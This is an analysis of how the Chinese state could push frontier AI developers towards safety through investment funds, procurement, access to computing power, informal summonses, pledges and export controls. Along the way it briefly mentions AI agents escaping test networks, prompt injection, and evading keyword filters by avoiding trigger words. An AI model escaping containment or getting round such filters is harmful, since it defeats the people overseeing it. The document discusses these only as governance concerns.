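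Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* explains that managers of national guidance funds rarely choose companies themselves. They pass the money to regional funds or private venture firms, which know the industry better. The funds are supposed to wait 15 to 20 years for their returns, but they usually have much less time. Each transfer also takes the money further from any official in Beijing who might care about loss of control. A venture manager who needs a successful listing within a few years has little reason to ask for a three-month delay.

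Cities also want their funds to build a local industry. StepFun, a Shanghai developer, raised more than 5 billion yuan in January 2026 from investors that included state funds from Shanghai, two of its districts, Wuxi and Xiamen, according to 陳's *中國版「xAI+特斯拉」來了*. Many cities would like to repeat the example of Hefei, which put 10 million yuan into a memory-chip start-up in 2016, when the start-up had no products or customers. The company raised 8.6 billion dollars when it listed in the summer of 2026, according to City News Service's *China Industrial Support Turns to Equity Investment From Cash Splash*. A city hoping for the same result from an AI developer would probably fear losing the company to another city if it imposed a strict safety condition.

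The national social security fund has more reason to be careful. It invests across the economy, so a cyber attack that damaged many companies would hurt it even if its AI shares did well. But it owns its stake in Moonshot through other funds, whose managers hold the votes and will be paid for Moonshot's success.

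## State purchasing and access to computing power

Chinese government offices and state-owned companies could ask for safety tests on the AI products they buy, and refuse to pay for products that fail, without any new law. Shareholders, by contrast, often gain when a developer launches early. The state also helps developers get computing power, which they need long before they have a product to sell. That help has become more valuable since 19 November 2026, when the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad.

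### How a buyer sets terms

A public buyer can make demands at several stages of a purchase. It can limit the tender to suppliers that have a certificate from a recognised laboratory or a product on an approved list. It can run acceptance tests before paying. The contract can set penalties for later failures, and a supplier that fails badly can lose its place on the list and, as a result, its other public customers.

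Minhang, a district of Shanghai, invited bids for a large-model platform in February 2026. According to the tender on 上海政府采购网 (2026), the city's procurement website, bidders had to show that they had committed no major legal violation in the previous three years and were not on the official blacklists of dishonest suppliers. If the bid included goods, they also had to declare that these met the standard for domestic products. The three-year condition could let public buyers exclude a developer that had received a heavy enough penalty for hiding an agent's escape, without a new procurement rule.

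Many offices buy AI as a packaged machine, a server with a model and software installed that runs on the buyer's premises. CAICT's *大模型一体机应用研究报告* (2025) sets out how customers choose one. They define the task, work out the computing power it needs, settle the security requirements, compare products and try a machine on their own data before signing. The trial typically covers functions, performance and compatibility. It would also be a good time to test what the model does with a network connection, because a supplier still waiting for a signature has a strong reason to cooperate.

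Cheng and Lim read two contracts that show how much state buyers can demand. One required Yitu, a facial-recognition company, to give the railway police in Nanjing the source code of the system it built for them and keep no copy. A buyer that can obtain source code could also ask for a version of a model that does not refuse requests, which is necessary to test properly for dangerous abilities.

The second contract, from 2024, covers cloud services Huawei provides to the Sichuan provincial government. If Huawei breaks its duties to protect and return the government's data, it owes 30 per cent of the contract's value. If it fails to report a major cybersecurity incident promptly, or won't cooperate with the investigation, it must refund every payment and add a penalty of 20 per cent. A developer could face the same terms for failing to report an agent's escape. But such a clause normally covers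 the service the customer bought, so it might not apply to an escape on the developer's own test network.

### Existing grades and lists

China has two large schemes that make security tests a condition of doing business with the state. The older one is the graded cybersecurity protection scheme, which the Cybersecurity Law makes compulsory. Operators assign each computer system one of five grades, based on how much harm would result if it were damaged. They register systems in the second grade and above with the police, and licensed assessors examine those in the third grade every year. The assessors check things like access controls, logs, backups, defences against intruders and staff management.

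These checks mainly test whether an outsider could break into the system. A buyer of a frontier model also needs to know whether the model itself could escape. Limits on network connections and good logs help with both risks, but an assessor could approve a well-defended system without learning what the model in it can do.

The other scheme produces the lists of "secure and reliable" products. Since December 2023 the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center has published results for processors, operating systems and databases, and state buyers use them when choosing equipment. Its assessors examine both the product and its maker, including the maker's command of the core technology and its ability to keep supplying and supporting the product. The lists mainly reflect a worry that a foreign government could cut off supplies or a foreign company could leave a backdoor.

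A list of approved AI models could work in much the same way, except that each approval would have to apply to a specific version and lapse when the developer changed the model substantially. Entries on the existing lists are valid for three years, while Moonshot has released a major model about every six months. The evaluation centre, which has a vice-chairman in TC260's working group on AI safety, could run this list too.

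### What the state asks for when it buys AI

In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* for government departments. Under the guidelines, offices should use only filed models for common tasks such as answering questions and drafting documents. This extends the filing system to models that only an office's own staff use, but it adds no check for frontier risk.

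The guidance also tells departments to plan for emergencies, control who has access, and detect attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for a model in the material it reads. It calls for human review or cross-checks between models to catch false statements. These measures protect the office and its reputation. The guidance encourages departments to explore AI agents but does not set out how to choose between suppliers.

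Its provisions for centralisation may be the most useful for safety. Provinces are to set up shared platforms, and counties should in principle use the models and computing power of higher-level governments. If that happens, a safety condition in some thirty provincial contracts would reach thousands of offices, and a province can afford testers that a county cannot. The Minhang tender suggests that districts still buy their own platforms, although Minhang may have wanted only software to run on the city's models.

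On 7 November 2025, TC260 invited comments on a draft guideline for developers, producers, installers and users of the packaged machines, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025). The draft sets security requirements for the hardware, data, model and applications. A second draft guideline covers AI chips, including their firmware, encryption and fault detection. An office could make either guideline binding on a supplier by copying it into a tender.

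Large customers also help to write such texts. Two of the biggest state banks and the data centres of several ministries helped draft TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide to the secure use of AI, alongside Alibaba Cloud and Huawei. In June 2026 the financial regulator issued its own guidance on developing and using AI safely in banking and insurance, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Banks care about leaks, fraud and wrong figures. They would also suffer badly from AI-assisted hacking, so they have perhaps the best commercial reason of any state customer to ask what damage a model could do to a network.

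### How much the state buys

The available figures show that many companies sell AI to the state, but not how much they earn from it. CAICT's *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* listed more than 50 large models in use by provincial and local governments. A later CAICT survey of companies that make packaged machines found that 74.5 per cent had one for government work, 61.7 per cent for finance and 57.4 per cent for health care. These percentages all fit a sample of 47 companies, which would mean that 35 had a product for government. CAICT put the whole field at close to a hundred companies.

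The same report cites a forecast by the brokerage Zheshang Securities that customers would need 150,000 machines in 2025, 390,000 in 2026 and 720,000 in 2027, when the market could exceed 500 billion yuan. These numbers are a poor guide to state demand because they include private hospitals, factories and banks, they are predictions rather than sales, and brokers have an interest in raising investors' enthusiasm. A count of winning bids would be much better evidence.

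It is also unclear which developers depend on state customers. Of the companies in CAICT's survey, 89.4 per cent installed open-weight models on their machines, and the report names the DeepSeek and Qwen families as examples. An office may therefore use a DeepSeek model while paying Huawei or Inspur for the machine. DeepSeek could earn little or nothing from the sale and might have made no promises to the buyer.

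State purchasing has less influence over a developer when the buyer gets a machine running the developer's model from another company. A strict buyer can make the seller add filters, restrict the machine's network access or replace the model. The seller cannot make DeepSeek test its next model before publishing the weights, though it could stop using models that arrive without test results. DeepSeek would notice only if many sellers did this together, and it might still decide that it didn't need them.

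A buyer's test, like CAC's filing test, comes only after the developer has trained the model. CAICT notes that packaged machines struggle with very large training runs, so rules for the machines would not cover frontier training. A developer could also sell a carefully tested version to the government and release a different one to everyone else.

Chinese developers compete hardest for consumers at home and users abroad. Neither group has to follow the requirements in government tenders, and many foreign users download the model weights. State contracts would matter more to a developer if state buyers judged the company's conduct as well as its product, for example by refusing any supplier that had released an untested frontier model anywhere in the world. Such a condition is legally and politically harder to write than a test for a single product.

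### Vouchers, public computing and domestic chips

The state can influence training more directly by deciding who gets help with computing power. One common form is a voucher that pays part of a company's bill. Shanghai offered three kinds in 2026, according to 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026). Computing vouchers subsidize renting processors to develop or use large models and agents. Model vouchers subsidize the use of other companies' models, and data vouchers subsidize the purchase of training material. The supplier must be unrelated to the applicant, which stops a corporate group from collecting subsidies for payments between its own companies.

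A city could ask for a safety plan before granting a computing voucher, or for test results before subsidising the use of a model. Shenzhen has done something similar with finished products. According to 深圳市政府's *2025年深圳市政务人工智能开放场景应用专项资金申请指南* (2025), the city's fund for government AI pays up to 5 million yuan for a product already in use, and officials may consider safety test reports when they judge whether it is practical. They don't have to consider these reports, and they judge products on usefulness, novelty and ease of copying. But the application already has a natural place for a test report.

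Public computing centres could impose safety conditions on their customers as well as subsidise them. The operator of a centre can see how many processors a customer uses and for how long, even if it can't see what the customer is training. It could require notice of very large runs, keep experimental agents on a separate network and preserve logs that the developer cannot delete. CAC and NDRC want government departments to use a national computing network that includes new data centres in western China. But their guidance concerns government models, and the large private developers mostly rent or own their computing capacity.

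The state already uses its position as a buyer to promote Chinese chips. CAICT advises customers in government, finance and energy to give particular attention to compatibility with domestic products, although it admits that Chinese chips still lag in performance. TC260's 2024 document for filings required developers to assess the security of the supply chain behind their hardware and software. Officials have reportedly advised companies against buying some foreign chips. In each case the state has accepted some loss of performance for security it values, so such a loss alone would not rule out a condition on frontier risk.

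### The American rule of November 2026

American controls previously restricted shipments of advanced chips to China and to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in foreign data centres. In January 2025 the chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies.

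Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

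Several provisions make the rule hard to avoid. It adds together data centres that share work, covers access through intermediaries, and can apply to chips installed years ago if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule also covers customers that train models on a Chinese company's behalf. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier must presume that the use is prohibited.

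The rule lets American officials consider licence applications case by case, as The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content can qualify for an exemption, but generative models cannot, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. ByteDance might therefore keep using foreign chips to recommend videos but lose access to them for training chatbots.

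The best account of the effects so far is a Reuters story based on anonymous sources, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. It missed that date partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The new rule had only just taken effect, so it cannot have contributed much to the delay up to late November. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but one source said the rule could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

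Moonshot has more to lose because it rents the computing power for its training and prefers foreign providers. It expects the gap between major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so K4 would normally follow in January 2027, but one source now expects K4 around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has looked for more capacity in Europe, but the rule applies there too if the data centre uses covered American chips and exceeds the limit.

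### Whether dependence would bring safety terms

A Chinese AI company that loses foreign computing power depends first on whoever has chips at home. According to The Business Times, Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. It could also rent from a private cloud company such as Alibaba. Neither arrangement gives a ministry a contract with Moonshot, so the company may not have to accept Beijing's terms, although officials can influence the chipmakers and cloud companies too.

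The state would have more leverage if chips were scarce. One of Reuters' sources said Moonshot believes the capacity available in China could not replace what it rents abroad. When there are too few processors for everyone who can pay, suppliers have to choose between customers, and a request from officials could determine who has to wait. State-owned providers such as China Mobile, which has invested in Moonshot, would be especially likely to comply.

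Officials might not use that influence for safety. The Carnegie Endowment argues that Chinese leaders favour growth when they feel technologically weak and tighten control when they feel strong. The softening of the 2023 rules on generative AI fits this argument. In the title of her analysis of the final text, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan called failure to develop the greatest threat to security. If this pattern holds, an official who found processors for Moonshot in 2027 would want K4 sooner and be reluctant to add three months of tests.

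The pattern rests on only a few policy shifts since 2017, and the Carnegie Endowment itself thought the latest one would be harder to predict, because technological confidence had risen while the economy weakened. The pattern also has a large exception. After 2022, while China was trying to catch up, CAC built the filing system and made developers test thousands of answers before launch. Beijing relaxed the requirements that companies could not meet, such as guaranteeing that all training data was true, but kept the political controls it cared about most.

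Frontier safety requirements would probably need the same degree of political support, or else place very little burden on developers. A state computing centre could begin by asking customers to report serious incidents, keep agents off the open internet during training and name someone who can stop a run at any hour. None of these would delay a model much. Tests for dangerous abilities would be a greater burden, because they need processors and skilled people that the developer would rather use for training. The centre could set aside computing time for the tests, so that a developer short of chips would not have to choose between testing its current model and training the next one.

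## Summonses, investigations and unwritten instructions

An official who wants a developer to keep its agents off the open internet can phone and ask. Chinese regulators do much of their work through calls, meetings and warnings. Companies usually comply, because the same officials decide on their filings, licences and share listings. These methods are faster than any law or standard and can do a company great damage. In 2020 and 2021, officials used them to stop Ant's share sale and to remove China's main ride-hailing app from app stores.

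### From a meeting to a shutdown

The table runs from the mildest tool to the harshest.

| Tool | Who uses it | How a company learns what officials want | Why it complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Ministries drafting a rule | Officials show it a draft or invite it to a meeting | It may get the rule softened |
| Window guidance | Regulators and economic ministries | A call or a meeting, with no published order | It will need the same office again |
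| Invited pledge | Industry alliances close to a ministry | It receives a text to sign | Its rivals are signing |
| Summons | CAC, market and financial regulators, local offices | Officials tell its managers what to correct | A penalty may follow |
| Enforcement campaign | CAC, the police and local offices | CAC publishes a list of problems | Local offices are looking for offenders |
| Investigation | CAC, the market regulator, security agencies | Officials question its staff | Obstruction makes the penalty worse |
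| Suspension | CAC, financial regulators, stock exchanges | A notice, sometimes a day or two ahead | App stores and exchanges carry it out |

Consultation warns companies about planned rules and gives them a chance to influence the content. By July 2026 the commerce ministry had discussed export controls on AI models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to a Reuters report cited in *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the American think tank FDD. etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) reports that when the ministry published its draft in October, two lawyers said the draft reflected several of the companies' concerns. The lawyers were quoted by a state broadcaster's media account, which would have been very unlikely to quote lawyers who disagreed.

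Window guidance takes its name from central banking, where officials told banks how much to lend without issuing an order. Companies cannot challenge such guidance in Chinese courts because it is non-binding. Regulators have many chances to give it to AI developers. Bit Wise found signs that CAC stays in touch with developers after a launch, much as it does with social media platforms.

A summons, or *yuetan*, is more formal. Officials call in a company's managers, tell them what is wrong and expect them to correct it. The Cybersecurity Law lets national and provincial authorities summon the head of a network operator when they find a serious security risk or after a security incident, and the operator must then remove the danger. An agent that broke out of a test network and attacked someone's servers would fit that description well. CAC can also order products withdrawn without going to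 court first (Stan, 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*).

In an investigation, officials can demand explanations as well as corrections. The 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to tell inspectors where their training data came from and how their algorithms work. An investigation can also end in an order to undo a deal, as happened with Meta's purchase of the agent start-up Manus (*DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says*, The Business Times, 2026).

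### Ant, Alibaba and Didi

On 2 November 2020 the central bank and three other financial regulators summoned Jack Ma and two Ant executives. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's listing and gave the summons as one of its reasons. Ant had been due to start trading on 5 November, after raising about 34 billion dollars. Ma had given up control by July 2023, when the regulators closed the case with a fine of about 7.1 billion yuan. That month Ant bought back some of its shares at a price that valued the company at roughly a quarter of what investors had been ready to pay in 2020.

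The antitrust inquiry into Alibaba took less than four months. In April 2021 the market regulator fined the company 18.2 billion yuan, or 4 per cent of its domestic sales in 2019, for making merchants sell only on its platforms. The regulator published its decision and required Alibaba to report on its compliance for three years. Within days, officials called in 34 other internet companies and gave them a month to check their own conduct. The companies then published promises to obey the law without having been fined.

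The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that CAC had suggested the ride-hailing company Didi postpone its New York listing and examine its data security. Didi listed anyway on 30 June 2021 and raised 4.4 billion dollars. Two days later CAC opened a security review and stopped Didi from registering new users, and two days after that it told app stores to remove the app. By the time Didi's shares were delisted from New York in June 2022, they had fallen more than 80 per cent below their offer price. CAC fined the company about 8 billion yuan that July and let it register new users again in January 2023.

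In all three cases officials acted within days or weeks, but the companies waited months or years to learn their final penalties. Each case ended in a formal penalty, but CAC kept part of its findings on Didi secret, citing national security.

AI start-ups are exposed in the same way. Since 2023, mainland companies that want to list outside the mainland have had to file with the securities regulator, so officials could hold up Moonshot's listing in Hong Kong without any rule on AI. Developers know what happened to Didi, so an official could probably get them to delay a listing just by suggesting it.

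### Advice on chips and travel

In the chip business, CAC has used a public summons and, reportedly, private advice for the same purpose. On 31 July 2025 it announced that it had summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the American company had designed for China. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In September the Financial Times reported that CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. The report relied on unnamed sources, and CAC published no order. If the report is right, private advice was enough to make some of China's richest companies give up computing power they wanted.

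Reports of travel limits also rest on unnamed sources. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that the company's parent was holding their passports. Officials apparently feared that staff would give away secrets or face pressure abroad. Such limits protect the technology without making it safer, and they keep Chinese engineers away from foreign colleagues who work on containment.

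### The campaign of 2026

CAC runs enforcement campaigns every year under the name Qinglang, "clear and bright". It coordinated the 2026 campaign on AI with the Ministry of Public Security, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026). HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* lists 14 kinds of problem that the campaign targeted, seven in each of two phases over four months. Most concerned filings, labels, fakes and harmful content, but the first phase also covered poor safety management of open-source models.

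That target could have led to checks on open weights, which the filing system misses, but CAC's account of the first phase, published on 6 July, gives little sign of them. CAC reports that officials took down nine open-source datasets but mentions no action against an open-weight model. Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* (2026) says the authorities removed all 14,000 products, but the Chinese verb CAC used means "dealt with" and can cover milder measures.

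CAC also described what individual companies had changed. Alibaba improved its keyword blocking, and Z.ai built a model to catch conversations that start innocently and turn towards something forbidden. DeepSeek added software to its data preparation that detects samples planted to manipulate a model. MiniMax was identifying and blocking people who used its AI to write viruses and phishing software, which is the closest of these measures to addressing frontier risk.

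CAC gives only totals and examples, which show that local offices have been active but not how well any of this works. Assessing MiniMax's system, for example, would require knowing how many malicious requests it missed and whether it could stop a patient attacker who never used the word "virus". In the second phase, CAC turned to disinformation, vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors and paid commenters.

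### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

In a September 2026 report, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of training their models on the answers of its Claude models. It said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had also secretly passed their customers' requests to Claude. According to Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims*, some requests came from engineers building a case-management system for a city's police, and included data for comparing a person's movements with police records. Others involved footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some near military sites.

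Within two weeks, CAC had summoned all seven companies and begun to focus on DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* (2026) reports that CAC sent officials to both companies' offices to interview senior executives and staff. Beijing reportedly feared that military, police and corporate secrets had reached the United States, possibly in breach of China's data security laws.

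All of this comes from one news report based on unnamed sources. Many other outlets repeated the report without adding confirmation. Neither company had commented when Stan wrote about it on 22 September, and CAC had not decided on a penalty. No outcome seems to have become public since. The inquiry did not stop DeepSeek from registering models for release abroad in October or completing its second funding round in November.

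CAC went after the companies that might have let Chinese data leave the country, which suggests that it was worried about data rather than copying. If copying had been the concern, it would have started with Alibaba, which by Anthropic's count had run more than 151 million exchanges with Claude, compared with about 23 million for Moonshot and 12.1 million for DeepSeek. Nothing in the reports suggests that CAC officials asked whether the models trained on Claude's answers had picked up dangerous abilities, or whether either company had tested for them.

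The inquiry also suggests that CAC learns a limited amount from its other tools, since it apparently found out about the leak from an American competitor. Anthropic dated DeepSeek's traffic to a fortnight in July, the same month CAC held up DeepSeek's data handling as a good example. CAC's praise was for a defence against poisoned data, not for preventing leaks.

### Seventeen signatures

Officials have put much gentler pressure on developers over frontier risk. In December 2024, 17 companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The alliance follows MIIT's guidance, and CAICT announced the text. The signatories include Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and ByteDance's cloud company, Volcano Engine, but not Moonshot.

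The signatories promised to appoint a specialised team and a leader responsible for safety. Before releasing or updating a model, they would have experts attack it to find its weaknesses (red-teaming). They also promised to tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and potential risks, take "appropriate" precautions with open-source releases, and study "uncontrollable elements" in agents.

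A company could keep all these promises and still release a dangerous model. The text covers tests of reasoning and of performance in fields such as education, health care, finance and law, but does not mention biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Companies should set "realistic" risk baselines, but they need not hold back a model that fails. Nor do they have to publish their test results, so SemiAnalysis's finding that very few Chinese models come with published results does not prove that any company broke a promise.

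Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compares the text with the commitments that a group of mostly Western companies made in Seoul in May 2024. Much of the wording is similar, but the Seoul signatories also agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and say what they would do if a model crossed them. Singer suggests that the Chinese government, still worried about the effects of its earlier crackdown on technology companies, found such red lines too restrictive. If so, the action against Ant and Didi made both officials and companies more cautious.

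Nobody is responsible for checking whether the signatories keep their promises. The commitments include no inspector, deadline or penalty, and mention only oversight by "all stakeholders". CAICT would be the obvious body to do the checking. AI Safety in China notes that it has a central role in standards, safety evaluations and these commitments. In July 2025 CAICT said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing.

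It said so when it published an expanded version of the pledge with several research institutes. The new text improves on the old one by telling companies to assess and prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk settings. However, it drops the passage about uncontrollable elements in agents, so the version current in the summer of 2026 did not mention loss of control, which had by then become the more pressing subject.

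AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek was absent from this second round. Its absence may mean little, because research institutes issued the new text and described participation by companies as a later step. That July, several signatories, reportedly including DeepSeek, also described how they were carrying out the original promises. But such self-reports are weak evidence, and a year later the Future of Life Institute still found no published safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

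The best reason to take the pledge seriously is that, according to Singer, the alliance's earlier pledge on self-discipline became a foundation for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. New America's *Translation* (2019) records that the alliance published a draft of that pledge in May 2019, and the rules took effect in 2022 and 2023. If the delay were similar, the promises of 2024 would become rules in late 2027 or 2028, around the time the mandatory agent standard is due. One precedent is weak evidence for a forecast, and the rules that followed the 2019 pledge mostly concerned content.

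### What officials can check

The informal tools are the party-state's best option in an emergency. Suppose CAC learned that a developer was about to publish the weights of a model that had broken out of its test network. The filing rules would not cover the release, and the agent standard does not exist yet. But CAC could summon the chief executive the next morning and ask for a delay, and few founders would refuse after what happened to Didi. CAC would have to act before the weights were public. Officials can use the same methods at the other stages that the written rules leave out.

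Unwritten instructions work best when the request is simple and officials can easily see whether the company has complied. They can check whether Alibaba has stopped ordering a chip, whether an app is still in the stores and whether an engineer has left the country. They could just as easily check whether a company has obeyed an instruction not to release a model yet. An instruction to make sure the model is safe is harder to check, because a company can add some keywords to a filter, hold a training day and report that it has complied, and officials without their own test would have to believe it.

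MIIT uses meetings to address product safety in the car industry, which it understands better than AI. In July 2026 it called in the main carmakers and told them to look for hazards in their own products and their suppliers' parts, assess their automated driving functions and monitor accidents, according to a newspaper of the National Bureau of Statistics (2026). The ministry said that inspections would follow. It could call a similar meeting with a dozen AI developers within a week. But inspectors would have no agreed way to tell whether containment at a company such as Moonshot was good enough, whereas car inspectors can rely on technical rules and test laboratories.

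Secret instructions are also hard to apply consistently. If officials privately tell DeepSeek to delay a model because it scored too high on a cyber test, MiniMax may not hear of it and may release an equally capable model. The next official may set a different threshold or forget that one existed. Investigations can also discourage reporting. A developer that is investigated after honestly reporting an accident will be slower to report the next one, and so will competitors that saw what happened.

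Foreign governments have even less information about unwritten instructions. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot released models with reduced cyber abilities in the autumn of 2026, while the commerce ministry was consulting on its export rules. Officials may have asked them to do so, or the companies may have anticipated the rules. Outsiders cannot tell which, so they cannot know whether the next models will have the same limits.

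## Export controls and limits on moving technology abroad

These companies may have anticipated a draft revision of China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports, which the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the science ministry published on 16 October 2026. Export controls could fill a gap in the filing system because they apply when a developer publishes a model's weights or moves a model abroad. The draft would ban exports of some AI hacking technology, but most of its AI entries protect Chinese technology from foreign competitors.

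### The catalogue and its licences

Chinese companies may export most technology without a licence, as long as they register the contract. They need a licence for technology on the catalogue's restricted list and may not export anything on its prohibited list. The law firm Akin notes in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that the catalogue is separate from China's controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

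To get a licence, an exporter applies to the commerce authorities, usually in its own province. They consult science officials and have 30 working days to decide. If they agree, they issue a letter of intent, and only then may the exporter begin substantive negotiations and sign a contract with the foreign buyer. The exporter then submits the signed contract and waits up to 15 more working days for the licence, which brings the contract into force. The two reviews can take about nine weeks, not counting the negotiations. An exporter that exports without a licence risks a fine, a temporary ban on foreign trade and, in serious cases, prosecution.

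The procedure in the old rules assumes a contract with a known buyer, so it is poorly suited to a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download.

MOFCOM extended the catalogue to AI during the dispute over TikTok. In August 2020 the first Trump administration threatened to ban the app unless ByteDance sold its American business. Three weeks after Trump's order, MOFCOM added several AI-related technologies to the restricted list, as Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* recounts. One was "personalized information push service technology based on data analysis", which describes TikTok's recommendation algorithm, so ByteDance now needed Beijing's approval to sell the algorithm with the app. Another was "artificial intelligence interactive interface technology". A December 2022 draft proposed limiting this entry to Chinese and minority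 languages.

### The AI entries in the October draft

The draft would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. It would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and restrict the export of the other 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

The entry closest to frontier risk would ban the export of AI technology that writes malicious code or alters it to escape detection. The ban would apply only if the technology passes set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI for finding software vulnerabilities, which defenders also need, would require an export licence. Other bans would cover models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law, and powerful AI agents for use in settings such as defence networks.

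It is unclear when a general-purpose model would count as hacking technology. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest that officials may consider whether a system is mainly meant for the sensitive uses in the draft. A narrow reading of the ban would cover a purpose-built attack tool but not a chatbot that writes equally good malware on request. A broad reading would prevent a developer from exporting a strong coding model without first weakening it. Developers don't know which reading will prevail, so they have a reason to reduce their models' offensive abilities now.

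The limits on large models are easy to misread. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes a restriction on models trained on "important data" that also have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten. Akin treats these as separate entries. A model trained on important data would need a licence whatever its size. So would the core technology of a model that meets any one of these conditions, whatever its training data:

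- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain respects.

Core technology includes weights, source code, architecture, intermediate versions saved during training, and methods for training a model or running it faster. "Important data" means, roughly, data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety. That entry does not cover a model if such data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training data and its developer met several other conditions, such as keeping the data out of the model's answers.

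By 20 October no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ calculations, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), which cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The largest had used about a fifth of that. Four had more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 models.

The two thresholds differ so much because large Chinese models use only a small part of the network for each word. A common rule of thumb estimates training calculations as 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters in use at a time and *D* is the number of word fragments in the training data. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, with 95 billion in use at a time. It would have to train on about 175 trillion fragments to reach 10²⁶ calculations, while a model of the same total size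 that used all its parameters would need only about 7 trillion. Models like Alibaba's reach the parameter limit first, though a developer could evade it by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters.

The top-ten condition is the vaguest. It covers overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety and training efficiency, and it names no organisation to do the ranking. Read literally, it could require a developer to get a licence because its model was one of the ten safest in the world. That makes sense if officials regard good safety engineering as valuable technology to keep in China, but not if the condition is meant to identify dangerous models.

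The restrictions on agents use similar measures, such as how many steps an agent can complete and how often it succeeds. They could therefore cover a capable agent that obeys its operators but not a weaker one that ignores instructions. None of the entries Akin lists refers to a model escaping its limits. In biomedicine, the draft bans exports of methods for making pathogens more dangerous, but has no matching entry for AI models that could explain those methods.

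### Open weights, apps and registration

MOFCOM would largely allow two common ways of reaching foreign users: online access and published weights. Foreigners could use a restricted model through an app, a website or a paid connection to the developer's servers, because MOFCOM considers the technology itself to remain in China. Xinhua reports that open-source releases of AI technology would qualify for automatic licences, so companies could export almost as soon as they had filed a report. AI technology that is already public would not be controlled.

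The automatic licences cover only restricted technology, so the bans would still apply to a new release. A developer could be allowed to publish a 3-trillion-parameter model but not a smaller one that was better at writing malware. If officials applied the ban to general-purpose models and could test them, this would be the closest Chinese law comes to a release threshold for a dangerous ability.

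Most of this is still a proposal. Consultation closed on 15 November, and two days later Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) still called the measures "proposed". On 20 November, Akin also described the scope as unsettled. In the previous two revisions, the first draft, from 2022, became final after about a year, according to Covington's *China revises catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export* (2023). Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* describes the second draft, of 2 January 2025, which MOFCOM adopted in a notice dated 15 July. At a similar pace, the new catalogue would appear between the spring and autumn of 2027. Both earlier revisions took effect on the day they were published, so developers may get no transition period.

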